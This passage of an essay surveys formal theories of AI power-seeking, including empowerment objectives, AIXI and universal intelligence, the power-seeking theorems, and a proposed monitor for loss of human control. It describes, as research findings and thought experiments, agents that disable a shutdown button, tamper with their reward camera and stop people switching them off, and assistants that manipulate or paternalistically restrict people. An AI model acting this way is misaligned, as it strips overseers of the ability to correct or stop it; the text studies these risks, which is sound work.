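Cannell proposes making AI safe by having it maximise the empowerment of others instead of its own. He describes an AI that maximises only its own empowerment as the pure form of the dangerous machine that is indifferent to us, and one that maximises only the empowerment of others as the pure form of friendly AI. He reasons from instrumental convergence that if wealth, health, knowledge and influence help with almost any goal, an AI could help people by giving them more of these things, without having to learn what each person values.

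He admits that the two kinds of AI would look alike at first. An AI whose goal is to empower people can do more for them once it has knowledge and resources, so it would begin by acquiring these for itself. He thinks this is probably bad news, because people might not be able to tell from what an AI says or does which kind they had built. He suggests testing AI systems in simulated worlds and inspecting their inner workings.

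Readers objected to the goal itself. One, citing a point by Charlie Steiner, argued that an AI trying to empower you would want you to gather resources and never spend them, and to want this yourself. This resembles the agent that never goes through a door. The same reader asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for you from one that spends Monday brainwashing you into a more effective money-maker, since either could leave you with more options on Tuesday.

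Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to earn the money itself. He also thought that designers could make the AI care more about the near future, and could use learned human values for short-term matters. These replies help, but using learned values gives up part of the original attraction, which was that the AI wouldn't need to learn them. In the essay, he expects that such an AI would eventually want to change some aspects of our minds, once they became what limited our options, and he thinks the changes would probably be in our long-term interest. People have less reason to agree if the projects they care about most do little to increase their options.

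### From the three laws to human power

The idea of a machine that protects people's options is older than Cannell's essay. In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect themselves. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use several forms of empowerment for similar purposes: self-preservation, protecting a human partner and responding to the human's actions. A robot designed this way doesn't need to understand words such as "harm". It has a reason to prevent both injuries and locked doors because they reduce what a person can do. Salge and Polani show in small demonstrations that the principle can work, but they don't show that it would work in a household.

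Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, think that a measure of human power should refer to goals. They imagine a wide range of goals that a person might have, and ask how likely the person would be to reach each one if they pursued it. A goal is a set of states of the world that the person might want. Their measure, which builds on a version from 2025, is

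*W*(*s*) = log₂ ∑ *C*(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*

where *C*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person reaches goal *g* from situation *s*, with less credit for reaching it late. The sum covers all the possible goals. The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person really has, but it does need a model of how people behave when they have a given goal.

The exponent *ζ* expresses a preference for reliable choices. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose which of two coins to toss, with a different outcome for each of the four faces. If *ζ* is 1, both have 1 bit of power. If *ζ* is 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, the first person still has 1 bit and the second has 0.

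Unlike empowerment, this measure can distinguish the fool from the genius. Suppose a person is in room C, in still air, and each of the four states is a possible goal. A steady person reaches any goal for certain and has 2 bits of power. A clumsy person, who ends up in the intended state 5/8 of the time and in each other state 1/8 of the time, has 1.32 bits if *ζ* is 1. Both have 2 bits of empowerment because their bodies can do the same things.

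An AI that maximises empowerment would offer as many choices as possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that an AI with their objective would stop adding choices when the harm from extra mistakes outweighs the benefit of extra options. If someone is twenty times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one, and *ζ* is 2, the best menu has about nineteen items. Their AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In a simple model where people make mistakes 10% of the time and care slightly about delay, it acts after an order and one confirmation. An AI that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask, since its calculation doesn't include human error.

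Any such AI also needs a rule for weighing one person's power against another's. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of −2^−*W* and add the scores up. Two people with 1 bit each have a total of −½ − ½ = −1. If one of them loses that bit, their score drops to −1, and the total stays below −1 however much power the other gains, because the other's score is always negative. No gain to the second person can therefore make up for taking away the first person's last choice between two things. This strong protection is a moral decision by the designers and isn't required by information theory.

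### From attainable goals up to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two approaches are related. They link them through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

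*B* ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions actually send ≤ empowerment

where *B* is a number that they calculate from human power.

The argument for the left-hand step imagines an observer who sees which goal came about and guesses that the person was pursuing it. If people usually get what they pursue, the guess is usually right, so events must carry information about the goal. For *N* equally likely goals that exclude one another, and with *ζ* equal to 1, the guarantee is

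*B* = log₂ *N* − *h*(*q*) − *q* log₂(*N* − 1)

where *q* is the average chance of failing to reach the goal, and *h*(*q*) is the entropy of an event with that chance. If people would do no better than random guessing, *B* is zero.

The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions transmit. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over many possible ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour.

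Here is the whole chain for one move in room C, with four equally likely goals and *ζ* equal to 1.

| Person and room | Human power | *B* | Goal revelation | Information sent | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady person, still air | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clumsy person, still air | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady person, gusts | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The clumsy person's actions still determine what happens, so they carry 2 bits, but most of that information is about fumbles rather than the goal. In the gusty room, the wind destroys the information before it can affect the outcome. The last row also shows why the proof needs *B*. Human power there is 1.32 bits and empowerment is only 0.45, so empowerment is not always an upper bound on human power.

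People who can reliably reach their goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but someone with a lot of empowerment can still be unable to reach any of their goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals, each to enter a particular room, and a board with seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. A robot can make either the rooms or the board respond to the person, but not both. With the board, the person can flip one switch or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore gives them the switches and keeps the rooms shut.

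Adding switches makes the gap as large as you like. The case is artificial, but the concern also applies to the real world, which contains far more things to influence than anyone wants to influence. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

Goal revelation can also stay high when a person never gets what they want. Suppose a person pursues one of two outcomes using a control panel that produces the chosen outcome 90% of the time and neither outcome otherwise. Then someone swaps the wires, so that pursuing either outcome produces the other one at the same rate. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the person's goal just as well, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, even though the panel now never produces the outcome they pursue. Empowerment has the same flaw, because swapping the labels on a set of buttons doesn't change how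 many results the buttons can produce. In practice, a person would soon notice the swap and press the other button. The failure is more serious when people can't learn the new pattern, perhaps because they make each choice only once or see the results years later.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, to see how often the measures disagree when the environment isn't designed to make them disagree. The best situation was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of the environments, and under goal revelation and *B* in 42%. These environments made agreement more likely, because every outcome in them was something the person might want.

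The researchers don't recommend any of the three measures as a safe objective on its own, but they propose a way to monitor AI systems already in use. They would use records of interactions to estimate how often people get what they were pursuing and how often they would have got it by chance. The difference is a lower bound on goal revelation, and a fall in it over time could be a sign that people are losing control. The researchers advise against training a system to raise this figure, because that would corrupt the measurement.

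### The threat model when the options are ours

If an AI values human options instead of its own, paternalism is a more likely danger than the AI taking over for its own sake. If it can predict what people will do and has enough influence to decide which choices they face, it could, for a person's own good, stop them from giving up options.

Suppose a person in front of the three doors wants to go through B because the people they love are there. A helper that cares only about the person's later empowerment, and looks far enough ahead to see where they will settle, has a reason to lock B and leave C open. Cannell describes a test by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which something similar happened. An assistant in a simulated grid opened doors for another agent without knowing its goal. When the assistant planned over a long enough horizon, it also moved aside to let the agent into a tunnel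 with a large reward at the end. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the agent's way because the tunnel offered few options.

A longer horizon solved the problem in that test because the tunnel led somewhere. It won't help when people want to close options permanently, for example by making a lifelong promise or giving their money away. An AI might also burden people with options they don't want. It could keep adding features to a tool, advise against every commitment or urge people to save what they would rather spend. Heitzig and Potham reduce this problem by counting goals that people can reach and by allowing for human error. In their model the AI eventually obeys an irreversible order, because if it never did, the person couldn't reach that goal. But they also expect it to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person very probably won't use them. They think it might also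 give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make them less able to reach their goals.

An agent can also gain options by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an assistant can harm a bystander by favouring actions that raise its user's present and future empowerment but lower the bystander's. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, this measurably reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the environments tested. In an extreme case, Shah and colleagues had the rest of a flock of 100 maximise one leader's empowerment. The followers all aligned with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction, and the leader moved the opposite way.

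People can lose power even when their options stay the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a person who is unconsciously pressured, in a conversation with an assistant, into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. The person can still submit a public comment that reflects their own values, but the paper treats them as disempowered because they have lost touch with those values. Empowerment would not capture this loss, and neither would a measure of attainable goals, because the person could still reach each goal if they pursued it.

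An AI that aims to empower people can still resist shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI whose help gives a person more power. It can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, the AI leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or its help is too valuable to interrupt. It disables the destroy button because destruction would end its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham also note that the AI might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

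The argument therefore derives the AI's own power-seeking, and its main added assumption is that people can do more with the AI than without it, which would be true of a useful assistant almost by design. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this behaviour is a problem if human power also rises. That depends on whether the AI has measured human power correctly, and a person who thinks it has not may need the button that the AI has disabled.

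## Does scoring intelligence by reward build in self-preservation and control?

Unlike empowerment, universal intelligence depends on how well an agent acts. Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed what they had in common into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". This statement doesn't mention survival, resources or control, so if the formula favours any of these, they introduced that bias when they turned the words into mathematics.

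### From a phrase to a formula

The first difficulty is how to tell an agent what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require language, which a dog lacks. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reward signal, much as an animal trainer uses treats. The agent always tries to collect reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but a tester can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

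An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, but which of two agents earns more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often make later rewards count for less, at a fixed rate. An agent that values each step at 95% of the one before hardly plans more than 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any such limit, because however far ahead an agent plans, some task requires planning further. They consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment sets the relative size of its own early and late rewards.

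The "wide range" is every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

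To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy *π* is then

*Υ*(*π*) = ∑ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum covers all the environments *μ*, *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of an environment, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it. No program can calculate *K* in general, so the exact score is out of reach. The formula still ranks some agents clearly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below a crude learner that just records which action paid off after each observation, because the learner gets something out of a great many simple worlds and Deep Blue gets almost nothing outside chess.

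### The highest scorer

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. For example, if one hypothesis has a 10-bit program and another has a 12-bit program, the shorter one starts out four times as likely. If the agent then sees something that had a one-in-eight chance under the shorter hypothesis but was certain under the longer one, the longer one becomes twice as likely as the shorter.

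AIXI then looks ahead. For each action it could take, it considers everything it might observe next, what it would do in response, what it might observe after that, and so on. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that its later choices will also be the best available. In symbols, with *m* as the last step,

*a*ₜ = argmax ∑ … max ∑ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × *ξ*(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ)

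The letter *a* stands for an action and *e* for a percept, which is an observation together with its reward *r*. "Argmax" picks the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible. Each sum averages over the possible next percepts, and each "max" represents one of the agent's later choices. The last term, *ξ*, is the probability of the percepts given the actions, averaged over all the hypotheses and weighted by their simplicity. This average is an interactive version of Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction.

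*Υ* is only a score, whereas AIXI aims to maximise reward, so a conclusion about AIXI doesn't automatically apply to every agent that scores well.

### Scoring the three doors

The table adds rewards to the three-door example in four ways, each totaling 1, and lists the most an agent can earn behind each door.

| What earns the reward | Door A (off) | Door B (two states) | Door C (four states) |
|---|---|---|---|
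| Entering the off state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching one particular state in room B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaching one particular state in room C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Being in either room | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, an agent that understands its world switches itself off and scores 1, while an agent that always keeps its options open scores 0 and so counts as less intelligent under the formula. In the last version, the agent avoids the off state but gains nothing from the larger room. Path entropy and empowerment rank C above B and B above A in all four versions.

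Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" The player keeps a note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time. The player says yes again, and the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

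Power-seeking therefore follows from this definition only when power helps the agent earn reward. Power can help, for example, when the agent doesn't know where the reward is. If exactly one of the seven states gives reward and the agent has no idea which, door C offers the best chance of finding it, because four of the seven states are behind that door and the agent can search the room. The power-seeking theorems in the next section extend this kind of reasoning.

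### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that they leave unspecified. They acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

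*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of universal machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. It can also bring the score of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the policy is a program that prints the digits of a fixed number.

A related construction in Leike's (2016) *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* can make AIXI itself follow any computable policy. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The prior is then weighted so that the twins seem far more likely than the originals. AIXI follows the policy to avoid this "hell", and because it never deviates, it never learns that the hell isn't real. A system that only predicts doesn't get stuck this way, because it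 keeps receiving data whatever it predicts.

With the policy "go through door B", such an AIXI would choose room B even if room C offered more reward. The same method could keep it from gathering resources, but would not reliably make it accept being shut down. AIXI abandons the policy when it expects almost no further reward from following it, and a reward maximiser usually expects almost none when it is about to be shut down.

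These machines are contrived, and nothing suggests that ordinary programming languages have such effects. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to single out the natural machines. Until someone does, the claim "AIXI would seek power" is mathematically incomplete, because its truth depends on which machine is used to define AIXI.

### Death as a reward of zero

Legg and Hutter restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so an agent can never lower its total reward by staying on longer. This choice of scale has an unexpected effect on AIXI, though it would be harmless in most of reinforcement learning.

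AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output. It can't exclude them all, because no general method can tell whether a program will run forever (the halting problem). Such a program might give a 50% probability to one percept, 30% to another, and leave 20% unassigned. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 20% as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, since an agent that receives no more percepts can take no more actions. They prove that a reward maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever.

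In the three-door example, suppose that each step in either room gives a reward of 0.6, and that each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Door A leads to the off state, which ends the agent's percepts. The rooms are worth 6 and the off state is worth 0, so the agent stays on. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the rooms are worth −4 and the off state is still worth 0, so the agent switches itself off.

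Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what the agent prefers. The off state would also give −1 per step, for a total of −10, and the agent would still prefer the rooms. But an agent that has stopped receiving percepts has no reward to subtract from. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain death, as long as another action offers some reward. If rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

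So the same agent, with the same intelligence, can avoid death or seek it depending on where its designers set zero on the reward scale. Even an agent that avoids death will risk it for enough reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a world where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 but carries a 50% chance of death each time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔. If the risky action gave 4 instead, always taking it would be worth 4⁄3, and the agent would take the risk.

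AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its world is, but it can learn only from dangers it survives. Martin and colleagues prove that as it survives, its estimated chance of dying on the path it actually takes shrinks to zero, whatever the real risk. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped. An AIXI that has survived many dangers may therefore be reckless, which is a different problem from the one Omohundro described.

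Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that computable agents may behave differently from the ones in their proofs.

The result also depends on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. They suggest that when a hypothesis stops making predictions, the agent could treat what happens next as unknown. One way to do this is to assume the worst. If the possible rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst is zero forever, so the agent behaves as before. If they run from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, and the agent no longer has a reason to seek the end of its percepts. This removes the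 odd reversal, but self-preservation now comes from pessimism, which Wyeth and Hutter say their interpretation doesn't by itself justify.

### Why an advanced agent might seize its reward

None of this explains why AIXI would seek control over anything beyond its own survival. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) offers a reason. An agent that has to learn its goal from a signal can't tell whether the goal is the signal itself or what the signal represents.

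They imagine a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that reward equals the number on the box and that reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent aims to control what the camera sees.

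People would object and switch it off, ending its reward, so an agent that plans far ahead must stop them. It can also always do a little more to protect the camera. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the agent would spend energy to cut its chance of losing reward from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps by building a defence against comets. Humans need some of that energy to grow food. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

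The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when information is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers want it to believe.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. It has enough possible actions that some way of securing its reward probably exists.
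6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

An agent that scores high on universal intelligence probably satisfies the first two assumptions, though Cohen says he has designed an advanced agent that violates the second. The third depends on how the agent initially weights its hypotheses, which in AIXI depends on the reference machine. The fourth depends on the agent's horizon, because an agent that maximizes only its next five rewards would lose too much of that reward by experimenting. The last two concern how vulnerable the world is. Someone could therefore accept the reward definition of intelligence and still reject the conclusion.

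Cohen himself thinks the third assumption fails for a program that only plays chess, because the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and stores the result in its memory". He expects the assumption to hold for agents that need a detailed model of the real world anyway, since the second hypothesis then adds little complexity.

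The designers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by pressing a button whenever it cheats, to mark the reward as false. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks repeated corrections like this might make the unwanted hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like researchers to find out.

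A deeper objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimisation target. The Hear This Idea interviewer compares training to breeding the best dog from each litter, where the dogs never learn that anyone is selecting them. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out from the score what each game requires. He argues that it therefore has to treat some observation as evidence of its goal, and can then interfere with that observation.

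The reply is convincing for agents that must discover new goals as they work, but weaker for a system that acquired its goals in training and no longer uses a reward signal. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but it weakens the inference from AIXI to the systems people build.

A third response is to change the design. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend that an agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent then has nothing to gain from rewriting the function, because it judges that plan by the current one too. Such an agent would differ from the rats that received reward directly from an electrode in the brain in a 1954 experiment cited by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). But this design requires a reward function that the agent can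 consult, and the agent with the magic box has to infer its goal from a camera. An agent that judges the future by its current function may also have Omohundro's reason to stop people from changing that function.

### Putting the agent inside its world

The tampering argument treats the camera and the wires as parts of the world, but AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. It could learn that its rewards stop when somebody reaches for the plug, but it can't represent the possibility that somebody will edit its program and make it act differently. The original AIXI therefore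 lacks one of Omohundro's drives, the drive to protect its goals from modification.

AIXI also has trouble modeling other agents like itself. Its hypotheses are all, roughly speaking, programs, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI. This is a serious gap in a theory that people use to reason about several powerful agents, or about an agent and its copies.

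The most direct repair has the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. In a very simple world where each percept copies the agent's last action, they prove that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never reliably learns the copying rule. A standard rescaling of its probabilities solves the problem in deterministic worlds. An adversary would have to choose the troublesome sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself.

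Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. This lets an agent reason about a world that contains agents like itself. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would approach improving itself, and self-improvement matters a great deal in arguments about an intelligence explosion. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest by making the agent a set of bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

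Embedding an agent lets it foresee more of the ways people could stop or change it, and foresight was one of the unstated assumptions in the case of the chess robot. A more realistic AIXI would thus have more routes from an ordinary goal to power-seeking than the original. But embedding doesn't give an agent a reason to survive. If only the off state is rewarded, an embedded agent will still go through door A.

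### Replacing the reward

Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They see this as a reason to study agents with other goals. Their generalised AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Its utility function assigns a value to the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which need not include rewards. One agent of this kind is Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which values surprising observations and so treats exploration as an end in itself.

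Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, which is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring that events in the very distant future make very little difference to a history's value.

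If designers treat missing probability as death, they must decide what value to give a history that ends. They could give the highest value to a history that ends when someone asks the agent to stop. The agent would then have no reason to resist the request, but it might have a reason to bring the request about. Shutdown no longer gets a value of zero by default, though choosing a better value is as hard as specifying any other goal.

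Without a reward, the agent still relies on its camera to observe the world. Its utility function gives the same value to any two histories with the same actions and observations, even if the state of the world is very different. An agent that values seeing a high number on the magic box can still hold a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera, unless its designers have found a way to give less value to histories in which it does so.

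## Do the power-seeking theorems show that most reward-maximisers seek power?

In the last section, we chose which states gave reward, and an agent rewarded only for being off switched itself off. People who worry about power-seeking can accept that such goals exist but argue that they are rare. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which choices are best under most possible reward functions, where a reward function gives each state of the world a number.

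### From visits to POWER

The theory starts with a world that has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and does not specify the rewards. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose the agent starts in one of the two states of room B, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. If it stays there, its visits to that state add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves to the other state and stays there, it makes 1 visit to the starting state and 9 to the other. Alternating between the two is never the only best plan, because the agent does at least as well by settling in whichever state gives more reward, so the theory can ignore it. An agent in the off state has only one possible list, with 10 visits to off.

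Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the total reward. If the starting state pays 0.3 and the other pays 0.8, the best plan is to move, for a total of 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals, averages this best total over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and *γ* is the discount, here 0.9. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets for being in its current state. The fraction converts the total into a reward per step. For the single reward function above, the result is (7.5 − 0.3) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.8, which is the reward in the better state.

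The simplest way to choose reward functions is to draw each state's reward independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The highest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), because *n* random points split the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length.

| Door | POWER behind the door | Chance that the door is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A (off) | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| B (two states) | 2/3 | 2/7 |
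| C (four states) | 4/5 | 4/7 |

The last column assumes no discounting, so the agent cares only about which state it settles in. It picks the door that leads to the best of the seven states, and each state is equally likely to be the best. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the three states just inside the doors, and each door would be best one time in three.

### Shuffling the rewards

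The table assumes that rewards are independent and evenly spread, which a critic could question, but the main argument doesn't need this assumption. It starts with any reward function and covers every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. Seven different numbers can be assigned to seven states in 5,040 ways. The highest number lands on the off state in 720 of them, in room B in 1,440 and in room C in 2,880. These proportions match the table's, whatever the seven numbers are.

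The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If door A is better than door C in some arrangement, the off state has a higher reward than any state in room C. Swapping the off state's reward with that of one state in room C makes door C better. Two different arrangements always stay different after the swap, so the arrangements that favour A can't outnumber those that favour C. Room C has four states to swap with, so when the choice is only between these two doors, C is better in four arrangements for every one where A is better.

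Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that at least as many shuffles favour one option as favour the other. Their theorems require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, as room C contains a copy of room B once we relabel two of its states. When it does, they prove that the state with more options has at least as much POWER under most shuffles. They also prove that moving towards the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach either set by another route.

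Exact copies are hard to find in complicated worlds. A further theorem, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, requires only comparing the places where the agent could settle. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost will kill the player who turns left, turning left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of places to settle. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to turn left, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

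The same theorem applies to any single state, not just shutdown. Six arrangements in seven also lead the agent to settle somewhere other than a given state in room C. Shutdown differs only because the agent can't leave the off state, whereas it can pass through a state in room C on its way to a better one.

The definition of POWER does not imply that optimal agents seek it. Suppose the agent can also wait outside the doors. From there it can reach eight states, including the one it is in, so its POWER is 8/9, more than in any room. An agent that maximised POWER would wait outside forever, like the agent that maximised empowerment. A reward-maximiser would do so only if being outside gave the highest reward, which is true for one goal in eight. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which the route through the more powerful position is a detour for two thirds of goals.

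### POWER and empowerment

Empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions could send to its later observations, is 0, 1 and 2 bits behind the three doors, which is the same order as for POWER. Both measures are also lower for room C than for room B if wind in C overrides half the agent's moves and drops it in a random state. The agent then gets the best reward in the room half the time and an average one the other half, so its POWER is ½ × 4/5 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.65, slightly less than the 0.67 of room B.

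Empowerment and POWER differ in how much they increase with extra options. Doubling the number of states always adds one bit of empowerment, but POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward. A room with 1,000 states has about 10 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.999, so an agent there would gain almost no extra reward from another thousand states.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER measures control better than empowerment does. Empowerment requires someone to choose a horizon, and in one of their examples the result depends on whether that horizon is an odd or even number of steps. In another, two positions have the same empowerment at every horizon, but from one the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently, while from the other its first choice limits the second. POWER is greater where the choices are independent, because an agent with preferences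 about both states can satisfy both. They say empowerment might be repaired by measuring the information shared between an agent's actions and its whole path.

But POWER shares one of empowerment's problems. It assumes that the agent will find the best policy, and one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, based on the best policies the agent knows about, so it measures the agent's ability as well as its situation. In their example, going right leads to three end states, but the agent can reach two of these only by finding one exact action out of an astronomical number. Going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Ordinary POWER is greater on the right, while the adjusted version is greater on the left until the agent learns how to reach the other states on the right.

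### Where the counting of options enters

POWER depends on which goals we average over. If we were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being off, the off state would have the highest possible POWER. Door C ranks first in the table because we gave each of the seven states the same chance of being the best.

Universal intelligence instead gives more weight to simpler environments, which can lead to quite a different result. Suppose every goal is to reach one particular state, and we describe the goal by naming a door and then, if necessary, a state behind it. Naming any door takes the same number of bits. The off state needs nothing more, a state in room B needs one extra bit, and a state in room C needs two. Each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so the two goals in room B have the same total weight as the single goal of being off, and so do the four goals in room C. Each door therefore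 has a one-in-three chance of being best, and the preference for larger rooms disappears.

A different toy language could favour any of the doors. The example is consistent with the theorems, since most ways of shuffling these weights would favour door C. But it shows that the counting of options comes from the distribution over goals, whereas with path entropy and empowerment it comes from the formula itself.

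### Agents that are not optimal

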